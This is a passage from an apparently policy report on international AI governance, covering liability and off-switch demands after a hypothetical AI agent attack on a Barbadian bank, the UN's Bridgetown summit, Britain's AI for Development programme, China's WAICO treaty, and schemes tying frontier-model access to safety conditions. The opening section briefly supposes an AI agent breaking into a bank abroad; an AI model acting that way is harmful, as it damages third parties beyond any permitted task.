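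The liability demand is reasonable in principle, because a company that pays for the damage its agents do abroad has a reason to test them more carefully, but it would be harder to enforce. A court in Bridgetown could order a Californian company to pay, but if the company had no property in Barbados, the bank would have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment. The bank would also have to prove whose agent had broken in. One way around the first problem is to make states liable, as space law does for damage on the ground caused by objects they launch. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million in 1981 after a nuclear-powered satellite broke up over Canadian territory. The United States would be very unlikely to accept the same rule for its AI companies.

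The off switch would work in only some emergencies. If a chatbot in the tax office began leaking private data, the government could have the developer shut it off within minutes. The switch would not help with Mottley's own example, because an agent attacking a Barbadian bank might be running on a server in another country, and its owner might have no customers in Barbados. It also would not stop an open-weight model that someone had downloaded. The more a hospital or port relies on a model, the more damage switching it off does, so the government would need a fallback.

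The demand is still partly fair. No other government had a say when an American directive led Anthropic to switch off two models in June, and Mottley wants buyers to have some control of their own. But Barbados has little bargaining power, because it has under 300,000 people and a company could decline to sell there. A clause that the whole Caribbean or the African Union put into its contracts would be much harder to refuse. President Macron, who has a stronger bargaining position, made a similar argument by video, saying that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to gain access to markets. By then 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Call (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

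### A call and a deadline

The Bridgetown summit produced no agreement, and its organisers had not planned to negotiate one. The hosts' closing declaration is a political appeal without firm funding. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. Brad Smith of Microsoft conceded that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but he also wanted it to spread faster in the Global South. Microsoft hopes to sell AI there.

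In his speech, Guterres asked governments to develop the framework "within the next year". At the closing press conference he made a weaker request, that they "begin discussions" on it, which a government could do by sending a diplomat to one meeting. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, said he would urge his successor to give the control of AI special attention.

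Gill named three occasions in 2027 for turning the idea into something practical: the second Global Dialogue in New York in May, the Geneva summit in June and the G20 summit in Manchester in December. Only the first two fall within the one-year period that Guterres set.

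## AI for Development and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The UN's Global Fund for AI is still a proposal. Outside the UN, donors led by Britain and Canada have been paying for AI laboratories, language data and policy advice in Africa since 2023 through the AI for Development programme. China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and 38 states have signed its treaty.

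### The £80 million announced at Bletchley

Britain and its partners announced AI for Development on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. The UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023) gives the total as £80 million ($100 million) for five years of work. The Independent reported that £38 million would come from Britain, £24.7 million from the Gates Foundation and £20.5 million from the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), which funds research in developing countries for the Canadian government. These add up to £83.2 million, so the £80 million figure is presumably rounded. The American aid agency USAID also belonged to the funders' group, but the three pledges cover the whole sum without it.

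According to the programme's website, AI4D, the launch combined and expanded four existing efforts. One was a partnership between IDRC and Sweden's aid agency that had supported African researchers since 2020. IDRC says the partnership's results included research networks, policy laboratories and an app for farmers in Kenya.

The British government aimed to create or expand at least eight AI laboratories at African universities, help at least ten countries write sound rules for AI, and bring the benefits of AI to the 700 million people who speak 46 African languages. Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister, welcomed the programme because she wanted African countries to be "producers, not just consumers". The programme's £80 million comes to about 11 pence for each of those 700 million people. That can pay for research and data that others build on, but not for a service that reaches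 everyone.

### Language data, compute and a laboratory in Ghana

Creating language data is a good use of a small budget. Most African languages have too little text online to train a good model, so someone has to make the data by recording native speakers, transcribing the recordings and translating sentences. Companies have little commercial reason to do this for a language whose speakers are mostly poor. Once the data exist, any developer can use them, and they could help prevent mistakes like the dangerous Tigrinya translations that the UN's scientific panel cited.

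Britain used the New Delhi summit in February 2026 to launch three projects with Canada. The New Indian Express' *UK to unveil AI initiatives for global south* (2026) describes them:

- the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which is meant to make AI tools available in 40 African languages
- a compute hub at the University of Cape Town, for African developers who cannot afford enough processing power
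- an observatory for responsible AI in South and South East Asia, which takes the programme beyond Africa

The languages hub is again meant to benefit up to 700 million people, although the number of languages has fallen from 46 to 40. The 700 million figure seems to include everyone who speaks the languages, and far fewer people will use the tools.

The programme supports laboratories including the Responsible AI Lab (RAIL) at a university in Kumasi, Ghana. According to the British foreign ministry (FCDO), the lab's lead researcher contributed to Ghana's national AI strategy, and the ministry's office in Ghana now funds the lab separately for policy work. This is a real result because a government writing its first AI strategy needs local people who understand the technology, but it does not show that the strategy is good or that AI has improved a clinic or a school.

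The donors seem to know that such evidence is thin. In October 2025, Britain, IDRC and the science funder Community Jameel started a £2.75 million alliance to promote the evidence-based use of AI, according to Engineering News' *UK backs new AI initiatives in Africa to promote safe, inclusive innovation*.

### What the aid cuts have done so far

Aid budgets have shrunk a great deal since the launch. The Trump administration closed USAID in July 2025, and the FCDO now describes the agency's involvement as "previous". IDRC currently lists itself, Britain, Germany and the Gates Foundation as the funders. Britain is cutting its total aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027, and Canada announced aid cuts in November 2025.

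The British and Canadian pledges to AI for Development appear to have survived aid cuts up to the New Delhi summit. Britain said the funding for its projects there was £58 million, almost exactly the £58.5 million that it and IDRC had together pledged in 2023. The three "new" projects were therefore probably funded with money already pledged. A bigger test will come around 2028, when the five-year programme ends and Britain has to decide whether to renew it from a much smaller aid budget.

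### China's proposal and its 13-point plan

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, a yearly trade fair and political meeting in Shanghai. China provisionally planned to put the headquarters in Shanghai, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). Li warned delegates, many of them from developing countries, that AI could become a "monopoly".

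On the same day, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which is not binding on any country, including China. Most of its 13 points are about development, including digital infrastructure, shared data, open-source software, lower energy use and training for poorer countries. In one point, on safety, China asks governments to assess risks, test AI systems, regulate them according to how dangerous they are, and share information about threats. The plan also supports the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, which did not yet exist.

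aicentral points out in *China Plants The Flag* that for a year no country formally announced it would join WAICO. Then 29 countries signed the founding agreement together on 16 July 2026.

### What the treaty asks of its members

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviews the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO has four purposes: to develop AI that puts people first and is available to all, to expand cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, to close the AI divide, and to address AI's risks jointly. It covers only civilian AI.

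WAICO will match countries that need AI products or services with countries that supply them. It will also support capacity building, joint research and open-source software, help members align their rules and technical standards, and work with the UN and other organisations. Safety is one of its four purposes, but its functions do not include testing models, investigating incidents or inspecting anyone. Members could agree on safety standards under the function for aligning rules, but they are not obliged to.

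Chinese officials present this as a balance between development and security. (The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".) President Xi Jinping told the 2026 conference that China would balance the two through laws, standards and ethical guidelines that keep AI safe and controllable, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). WAICO itself heavily favours development. Its priority is capacity building, and the state news agency Xinhua has assured governments that joining will not place unnecessary limits on their AI development. A country worried about frontier AI might want WAICO to limit other members' AI development, particularly China's.

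WAICO is independent of the UN but promises to uphold the UN Charter and help carry out the Global Digital Compact. Guterres attended the signing and, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), called the organisation a "natural development" of a governance initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023. Magliveras thinks that if WAICO produced its own rules, the UN would find it hard to leave them out of its discussions. The 38 signatories have about a fifth of the votes in the General Assembly, so a common position among them would have some influence there.

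### Thirty-eight signatures and two approvals

Eight more countries signed soon after the ceremony. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese technical standards, lists the first 37 signatories. Its Asian group has 16 countries, including Russia. Another 13 are in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Georgia and Serbia). Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa signed, but India and the Western countries did not. By November, there were 38 signatories.

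The treaty needs three ratifications, not just signatures, to enter into force. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026 (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026), and Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. That makes two known approvals, one short of the number required. In November, WAICO was still preparing to operate and had no projects of its own.

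It did not have a settled budget either. Under the treaty, members will pay yearly contributions based on the Universal Postal Union's system of ten classes, plus a lower one for the least developed countries. The organisation may also take money from other governments, companies and individuals if its Council approves, and it can earn revenue from projects.

Most of what developing countries have been promised so far comes directly from China. Xi pledged 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars over five years, and new centres for cooperation with regional groups such as the African Union. China also plans to bring its Mazu weather-prediction system to 30 countries. If the 134 countries in the UN's developing-country bloc shared the training places equally, each would get about seven a year. That would be useful to a small ministry but would make little difference to a country the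 size of Indonesia.

### Who decides, who pays and what each does about safety

| | AI for Development | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The donors, although African institutions run many of the projects | A Council of all members, by consensus or, failing that, a two-thirds majority |
| Who pays | Britain, Canada's IDRC and the Gates Foundation | Members, according to their contribution class, and outside donors |
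| What poorer countries get | Laboratories, language data, compute and policy advice | Training, technical cooperation and matching with suppliers, once it operates |
| Safety | Help with national rules and responsible use | Shared standards and discussion, with no testing or inspection |
| Position in late 2026 | At work since 2023 | Signed but apparently not yet in force |

On paper, WAICO gives poorer countries much more control. If Zambia ratifies, it will have a vote on WAICO's Council, whereas no African government has a vote on how Britain spends its £38 million. China has no veto. If all 38 signatories joined, a quorum would be 26 members, and 18 of those 26 could pass a decision even if the other eight objected.

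Magliveras worries about the opposite case, in which few signatories ratify. With only three members, two could hold a valid meeting, and if one abstained, the other's vote would decide. However many members join, China will host the Secretariat and probably pay one of the largest shares of the budget. Countries that depend on Chinese training and equipment may also hesitate to vote against China.

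Neither initiative does much about frontier AI. The British programme's safety work covers how African governments and researchers use and regulate AI, which is worthwhile but doesn't affect how OpenAI or DeepSeek tests a model. WAICO could matter more, because China is home to several leading developers and has agreed to discuss risks with other states in the organization. To reduce those risks, the members would have to turn discussion into standards, and China would have to apply them to its own companies.

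### The case that sponsors are buying influence

The Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reports that analysts interviewed by Reuters thought China wanted to set rules for AI as well as sell it. China could offer developing countries cheap and open-weight models while building a coalition around access. SESEC asks whether WAICO's open structure will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards in practice.

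Standards are a good way to gain influence because they look technical. Suppose WAICO's members agreed on a common format for AI systems in hospitals, and Chinese companies already used it. Those companies could sell to every member without changing their products, while an American or Brazilian competitor would have to redesign its own. Officials trained on Chinese systems might also find it easier to keep buying them.

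Free models can also create a market for hardware. At the 2026 conference, the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and planned to let anyone download it. Even at half a byte per weight, the model would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, or about 18 high-end chips with 80 gigabytes each. A ministry that downloads it for free must still buy or rent the hardware to run it. Huawei showed a large computing system without American chips at the same event.

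The conference that hosted the treaty signing was also a trade fair. It produced intended purchases worth 20.36 billion yuan, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). That is about $3 billion, the same as the target for the UN's Global Fund. Intended purchases are not contracts, and companies would probably have agreed many of them without WAICO, so the total is only weak evidence about China's motives.

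Other sponsors also have commercial aims. David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, linked the New Delhi projects to British "jobs, growth and prosperity". An American executive order of July 2025 set up a programme to export complete packages of American chips, models and software. The United Arab Emirates has a $1 billion AI initiative for Africa that involves the Abu Dhabi Exports Office, which can lend to governments that buy Emirati products. In Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026), an official from the office mentions strong interest from Emirati exporters.

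The terms of the help matter more than the sponsor's motives. An African university can use a Masakhane data set with any company's model, so Britain gains some goodwill and influence over policy but few guaranteed sales. A government that borrows from Abu Dhabi to buy Emirati technology must repay the loan even if the product disappoints. WAICO's terms are still too vague to compare with these two, but its plan to match buyers with suppliers could easily end up promoting its largest supplier's exports.

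### What recipients gain from having a choice

Governments in developing countries often join despite knowing all this. Ethiopia's technology ministry presented its membership of WAICO as a sign of its commitment to AI and to international cooperation on technology (Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026)). Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading international institution. Xiong (2026), in *When the South Writes Its Own AI Rules*, gives a fuller version of the supporters' case, in which the founding states first need the means to build and govern any AI system, before they turn to governing frontier systems that they do not build. Western bodies have largely left that need to others. aicentral cites a study that compared WAICO with 15 existing AI governance bodies and found that none of the eight Western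 or like-minded ones put development at the centre.

A country that joins one sponsor's programme can still join another's. *South Africa Will Not Pick a Side* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said his country would not align itself with either Washington or Beijing on AI, less than three weeks after it signed the WAICO agreement. Two months later, South Africa signed the Finnish and Norwegian Call for controls on frontier AI. Kenya also signed both texts, takes part in the network of safety institutes and receives money from AI for Development. Neither country seems to have been penalised for this, and each can ask the next sponsor for better terms.

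This strategy works best while countries can easily switch suppliers. Open data and open-weight models help, because a country can move them from one supplier's computers to another's. Chips are harder to switch, since software written for Nvidia's chips often needs a lot of work before it runs well on Huawei's. The Zimbabwe Mail's *Twenty-Nine Nations Unite to Shape the Future of Artificial Intelligence* expects rivalry between the great powers to bring Africa more investment in infrastructure and skills, but warns that countries could get caught between competing systems with different standards. India was in a position to stay out of WAICO because it has a large technology industry and joined a US-led partnership on supply chains in February 2026, but Togo and Lesotho have far less to bargain with.

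Competition between sponsors could also weaken safety conditions, as Gheorghe argued about nuclear reactor sales. If Britain made compute conditional on a working AI regulator and China did not, a government in a hurry would probably choose the Chinese offer.

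## How the cases compare, and four ways to join safety with development

Of the eleven cases in the table, only the IAEA both inspects its members and gives them regular aid. The AI initiatives either give aid without checking anything or ask for checks that nobody yet has to accept.

| Case | Main aim | Members | US and China | Legal force | Money for poorer countries | Verification | What a poorer country gets |
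|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Safety | 28 countries, EU | Both | Declaration | None in the text | Government tests, if companies agree | A nominee on the scientific panel |
| Seoul, 2024 | Safety, with innovation and inclusion | 27 countries, EU; 16 companies | US; one Chinese company | Declaration and company pledges | None | Companies judge themselves | Promised training; for Kenya, a part in joint tests |
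| Paris, 2025 | Access and growth | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | China | Declaration | $400 million fund | None | Possible grants for data and open tools |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Access and growth | 90 countries, two organisations | Both | Declaration | None | None | Shared tools and examples |
| IAEA | Both | About 180 states | Both | Treaty | Just under €100 million a year | Inspectors | Equipment, training, fellowships |
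| OpenAI's forum (proposed) | Safety, and access for those who comply | US and ten countries' institutes | US; China unclear | Voluntary standards | None | Shared measurements and reports | Access to models, on conditions |
| Finnish and Norwegian Call | Safety | 32 states, European Commission | Neither at launch | Declaration | None | Asks for independent evaluators | Promised expertise |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Safety | 18 national leaders, 11 AI leaders | Neither at launch | Declaration | None | Asks for independent evaluators | Published test results |
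| UN panel, Dialogue and Bridgetown | Both | Open to all 193 states | China; US opposed the panel | Recommendations | $3 billion sought | None yet | A seat by right, training centres |
| AI for Development | Development | Britain, Canada, Gates Foundation | US until 2025 | Grants | £80 million | None of frontier models | Laboratories, language data, compute |
| WAICO | Development | 38 signatories | China | Treaty, apparently not in force | No settled budget | None | A vote, and training |

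### Membership and the strength of safety terms

Safety terms weakened as membership grew across the four summits from Bletchley to New Delhi. Group size was probably not the cause. The IAEA has far more members than any of the summits and the strictest rules in the table, and the Finnish and Norwegian Call grew from 20 states to 32 even though it asks for mandatory testing. A government can evidently want both more AI and stricter controls on it, since Kazakhstan is on the Finnish president's published list of the Call's first signatories and, like Kenya and South Africa, had also signed the WAICO treaty.

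A better guide is whether the United States and China both signed. At launch, neither country had signed the two texts that call for independent evaluation of frontier models. Both signed the New Delhi text, which calls for almost nothing. Bletchley is a partial exception, because both governments accepted the sentence about catastrophic harm, but Britain left China out of the agreement on testing. The IAEA is another, though as nuclear-weapon states the two countries do not have to open all their nuclear material to inspection. A national industry alliance in China has organised a separate safety commitment for Chinese companies, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

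No AI initiative has yet tried the kind of bargain at the centre of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries get help in return for accepting rules. The Paris fund and AI for Development provide money without requiring governments to accept any rule about frontier AI, while the Call proposes rules but offers no money. The evidence on how such a bargain would work for AI therefore comes mostly from other fields.

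### What countries could share, and what could go wrong

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) provide the fullest study of the question in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. They define benefit sharing as efforts to speed up other countries' access to AI's economic and social benefits, and they find three motives behind it. Some people want poorer countries to grow faster, some want those countries to control their own technology, and some want leading states to gain allies, customers or support for safety rules. The last two can easily conflict. If the United States offered a country cheap computing on condition that it used only American cloud services, the United States would gain a customer, but the country would have less control over its own technology.

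Countries could share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or the money made from AI. These options differ a lot in cost and danger.

Compute is the most flexible of the resources. A donor can offer it over the internet, increase or withdraw it, and check whether the recipient is running a suspiciously large training job. But compute is of little use without skilled people, and they tend to leave. In 2022, only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there.

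Access to finished systems is cheaper to provide but can be expensive for users. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of average income in a low-income country. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix does, though customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price.

Money is the most useful to the recipient, who can spend it on AI or on something more urgent. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Governments could also tax those profits and spend more on aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 OECD donors exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income.

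Dennis and colleagues worry that sharing could spread dangerous abilities in two ways. More people could misuse a powerful model, and sharing could create more competitors at the frontier, each with a reason to cut testing short. The effect on competition is hard to predict, because a country that expects a share of the gains may give up an expensive race, while one that receives the technology itself may decide it can now win.

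The danger therefore depends mainly on what is shared. Sharing the weights of a frontier model is the riskiest. Giving access to a model through a company's interface is less risky, because the company can still watch for misuse and block it. Money, internet cables and a tool that reads X-rays carry little risk, and Dennis and colleagues want donors to start with projects of that kind.

They also take seriously the idea that markets may do most of this anyway. Prices are falling, and people in most countries can already use the leading chatbots. That is a good argument against subsidising ordinary chatbot use. But falling prices do not help the third of the world's people without reliable internet access, and no company has much reason to collect medical data in Tigrinya.

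### Conditional access

Under conditional access, a government that wanted frontier models or advanced chips might have to report incidents, admit evaluators and stop companies from reselling the chips. If it broke the rules, the suppliers would stop providing them.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists shared resources as a way to attract states that are far from the frontier. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) takes this idea furthest by proposing that a single treaty body develop the most advanced AI. Its members would forbid anyone else to do so and would share the benefits. Safety and development would still conflict, because the consortium would want researchers from everywhere but would have to screen them for security.

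OpenAI is the most prominent supporter today. At the 2026 G7 summit in France, Altman and other company heads discussed a standards forum with the leaders. Lehane said afterwards that he hoped the standards would lead to "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models" for democratic countries (Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*). Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators but cannot compel them.

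The nuclear bargain is the closest precedent, and it suggests that conditions work best when suppliers impose them jointly. AI suppliers do not, so a government that dislikes the American terms can download a Chinese model.

A deeper problem is that conditional access puts pressure on the wrong countries. The countries that most need help with access have no frontier developer, so a promise from them to regulate one is worth little. The United States and China have frontier developers and do not need anyone's permission to use the technology. Conditions could matter more for a country like the United Arab Emirates, which has money, electricity and its own AI developers but imports its chips.

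The conditions may also have little to do with safety. Under OpenAI's programme for foreign governments, partner countries commit to invest in Stargate, the company's data-centre project in the United States. Washington relaxed its chip restrictions on the Emirates after they gave support in the Iran conflict, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. A supplier that trades access for investment or military support will find it harder to convince others that its later conditions are purely about safety.

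This is why many poorer countries suspect that safety rules will become a barrier to entry. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state could restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. They also note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's inequalities have become more contentious over time. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, similarly discuss benefit sharing in the context of existing power imbalances and the rivalry between the United States and China.

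The objection is strong, but it applies more to some rules than to others. Requiring every country to have its own AI safety institute would exclude most of the world. If the rule were only that somebody competent must have tested the system, a small country could rely on a neighbour's tests. In an essay in IPS Journal, a former OECD chief of staff points to the OECD's convention against bribery as a model. Its members may use different laws as long as the results are comparable. Specialists assess each country, and the members approve the assessment by consensus minus one, so a government cannot block criticism of itself.

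There is also a moral objection. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, whether or not they helped create it. One of its examples is the obstetric forceps, which a family of London surgeons kept secret for more than three generations while women died in childbirth. Volvo, by contrast, let every carmaker use its three-point seat belt for free.

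On this view, cutting off a country's clinics from AI because its government broke a rule punishes the wrong people. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept limits on harmful uses, and they doubt that AI is yet necessary for most human rights, so their argument is stronger against withholding a medical tool than against withholding the weights of frontier models.

Tanner and colleagues report that Guterres has asked for "locked-in access" for developing countries. This is hard to combine with a system whose only penalty is withdrawing access. One compromise would be to withhold only new models as a penalty and let hospitals keep the ones they already use.

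### Testing and incident response as aid

Donors could instead pay for safety work directly by training evaluators, funding tests in local languages and setting up teams that respond when an AI system breaks into something. The recipient would not have to promise anything in advance, and the donor would get earlier warnings.

Much of this is cheap. If an incident-response team cost $1 million a year, one for each of the roughly 25 low-income countries would cost about $25 million a year, under 1% of the $3 billion that Guterres wants for the UN fund. Established institutes can also give away existing work. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) suggests that sharing early research results, test methods and perhaps software would save other institutes from repeating the work.

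Finland, Norway and their co-signatories support this approach, and so does Guterres. "Safety must travel with the technology," he said in Bridgetown (Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*). The joint tests that Singapore led in ten languages, with Kenya taking part, come closest to it in practice.

The weakness is that a poor country's evaluators see a frontier model only after its release, when they can warn their own clinics but cannot stop the developer. Accascina has this gap in mind when he argues that the UN deals with the demand side of AI, meaning how countries receive and use it, but is absent from the supply side, where companies build, test and release it. When the US government partly lifted its suspension of Anthropic's most capable model in June 2026, it gave about a hundred American institutions access first, and nobody represented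 the rest of the world in that decision.

Accascina proposes starting with a small UN evaluation unit rather than an agency. The unit would be built from existing parts such as the UN's computing centre, and the companies would be invited to give it the access they already give the British and American governments. They might agree, because a UN test would reassure customers in countries that do not fully trust either government.

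He is mostly right about the UN. Its scientists do study frontier models, and since he wrote, Guterres has asked for independent evaluation of them, but no UN body examines them before release. The proposed unit would be a modest and useful start, but it would depend on the companies' consent, and a government that called a research panel an overreach would probably tell its companies to refuse.

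Accascina's historical comparison is also a little too hopeful. He notes that only four years passed between Eisenhower's speech and the opening of the IAEA, but the treaty that extended inspection to whole countries did not come until 1968.

There are also practical problems. Trained evaluators may emigrate or join a company. Tests for biological danger contain questions that could help an attacker, so the leading institutes will not share everything. Richer governments may count a training course as their whole contribution to development, even though a country that can test AI well may still be unable to afford to use it.

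### Separate bodies with a division of labour

A third possibility is to pursue the aims through separate institutions, with one body handling safety and others handling access. Ho and colleagues designed their four institutions this way. Their Frontier AI Collaborative would obtain or develop useful systems and work with local businesses and charities to distribute them, while a different organisation set the rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes another four-part scheme, by Belfield, in which no part is mainly an aid body. The parts are national rules based on compute, an agency like the IAEA, an agreement on secure chips, and a US-led partnership to build frontier AI.

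The best reason to separate safety from development is that an organisation that promotes a technology tends to regulate it badly. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics thought it was too lenient with the industry. Japan's nuclear regulator sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the government replaced it with an independent one after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. The IAEA has the same conflict. Syria, for example, wanted its help with a power station while the agency was investigating the country.

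Separating promotion from regulation reduces this conflict but does not remove it. Congress removed the promotion of aviation from the Federal Aviation Administration's mandate in 1996, and the agency still approved the 737 MAX. A regulator can be too close to an industry without any formal duty to promote it. The objection is also weaker against bodies that provide testing as aid, because they promote only the ability to find faults.

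The work is already divided among separate bodies, though nobody planned it. Safety institutes test models, AI for Development pays for language data, and WAICO promises training. One advantage is that a quarrel in one body does not stop the others. For example, the joint tests continued when the United States closed its aid agency.

But rich countries dominate the bodies that deal with frontier safety, and poorer countries have most of their influence in the bodies without power over developers. An AI aid body would probably depend on voluntary contributions, as most of the IAEA's technical cooperation does.

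The IPS Journal essay criticises the Security Council's September meeting for a similar imbalance. Bengio was the only briefer from outside the industry. Apart from member states' representatives, the speakers included no women and nobody from the Global South or civil society. The Council could easily have invited Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the UN panel with Bengio. The briefing also left out AI's effects on jobs and inequality, which the essay describes as potentially as serious as losing control of AI agents.

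The complaint about the speakers is fair, and the problem would be easy to fix. The complaint about the subjects is less convincing, because the Council's job is peace and security, and a debate on wages there would probably have achieved little. Still, somebody has to take up the subjects the Council leaves out, and the UN bodies that discuss jobs and access have much less power.

Some dangers also go unchecked because no body takes responsibility for them. A mistranslated prescription is too ordinary for an institute that studies biological weapons, and an aid agency that pays for the translation tool may assume that someone else has checked it.

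### One forum with both aims on its agenda

Governments could also discuss safety and access in the same forum, so that each side can ask for something in return. A country that wants compute could offer to support common testing, and a country that wants incident reports could offer to pay for response teams. Dennis and colleagues recommend a forum for such bargaining and suggest the UN's Global Dialogue or the summit series. This approach also fits China's position that development and safety deserve equal weight.

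The Bridgetown summit came closest to joining safety with development. It held one roundtable on risk and one on access, but did not link the two through any bargain. Gill told Goldberg that he wanted cooperation to strengthen national approaches "without imposing a single model".

The usual objection to joining safety with development is that development dilutes safety, and the summit series seems to prove it. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues thought the series could become a good place to discuss AI's benefits, but only if many more low- and middle-income countries took part. Within 13 months, many more had taken part, and the New Delhi Declaration had dropped catastrophic risk.

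However, the objection blames poorer countries too much. Governments can promise to share data sets without deleting a sentence about biological weapons. France and India chose the agendas, and an American government hostile to safety rules had to be able to sign in New Delhi. The danger of a mixed agenda is that it makes such omissions easier, because a host can announce a fund or a charter and call the summit a success even if the harder half of the agenda has produced nothing. A rule that every meeting must report on earlier safety promises, such as the thresholds from Seoul, would make this more difficult.

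A forum also needs its members to send suitable officials. The IPS Journal essay notes that the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, works because its members send officials with roughly the same job. Few countries have an AI ministry, and none of those ministries can investigate or punish companies. A small state might send its telecommunications minister to negotiate with a larger state's head of cybersecurity.

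Small states often want a forum to give them a say in decisions. Alicia Todd, who heads ParlAmericas, a network of parliaments in the Americas, told a Caribbean conference that people there were all getting access to AI, but that the real divide was in influence over it. Andrew Wheatley, a Jamaican minister, added that one position from CARICOM, the Caribbean community, would carry more weight than 15 separate ones (Jamaica Information Service, *Caribbean Countries Encouraged to Pursue Coordinated Approach to Governance of AI*, 2026).

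### A worked example: a frontier model for an island's clinics

Suppose an island state of 300,000 people wants a frontier model to summarise patients' notes and answer nurses' questions. Each person visits a clinic four times a year, or 1.2 million visits in total. Each visit uses 2,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, or about 1,500 words each.

Dennis and colleagues give a price of about $18 for a million tokens in and a million out, for a leading model of early 2025. The yearly bill is then:

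1.2 million visits × 2,000 tokens = 2.4 billion tokens each way

2,400 × $18 = $43,200

Even if the real system used ten times as much, it would cost about $1.44 per person a year. A health ministry can probably afford these prices, though they are a serious burden for an individual in Ethiopia, where $18 was about 17% of monthly GDP per person. The ministry's harder problems are knowing whether the model is safe for its patients and whether it will still be available next month.

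| Arrangement | What the government must do | What it receives | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional access | Pass a law on incident reports, appoint a regulator and accept outside checks | A current frontier model, perhaps at a discount | Tests in its own creole; protection if the supplier withdraws |
| Testing as aid | Provide staff and local questions, and share its results | Test methods, other countries' results and help with a response team | The model, which it must buy |
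| Separate bodies | Apply to one body for money and follow another's safety findings | A grant and published test results | Anyone responsible for the whole system |
| One forum | Send delegates and agree a position with its neighbours | A say in future terms | Anything that the clinics can use this year |

Conditional access adds little here, because the ministry could probably buy an ordinary frontier model without joining anything. Conditional access would matter if a supplier restricted the model. For example, the ministry's security staff might want a model like Mythos to find flaws in the hospital's computers before an attacker did. Dennis and colleagues think that sharing such defensive tools could also protect the country that shares them, since attacks spread across borders.

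Testing as aid deals with the problem most likely to hurt a patient. Suppose the ministry writes 3,000 questions in the local creole, and two nurses each spend five minutes on every answer. That takes 500 hours, or about three months of one person's work. If the model confuses two medicines, the ministry finds out before the clinics use it and can restrict it to English or to paperwork. With separate bodies, the ministry might get a grant for the system and a foreign report that the model passed its tests, and discover the errors in creole only after one affects a patient.

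Suppose the supplier's government suspends foreign access for 18 days, as Washington did in June 2026. About 59,000 visits would take place without the model. Under conditional access, the island could lose the model even if it had followed every rule, unless the agreement also bound the supplier. The other arrangements do not prevent a suspension either, though a forum might eventually produce a rule against sudden ones.

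The ministry could keep an open-weight model in reserve. A model as large as Kimi K3 would need about 18 chips. At the $50,000 per chip assumed earlier for the UN fund, these would cost $900,000, more than 20 times the yearly bill for the hosted model. A much smaller model would be enough in an emergency, and several islands could share the machines. The ministry would have to test that model in creole as well.
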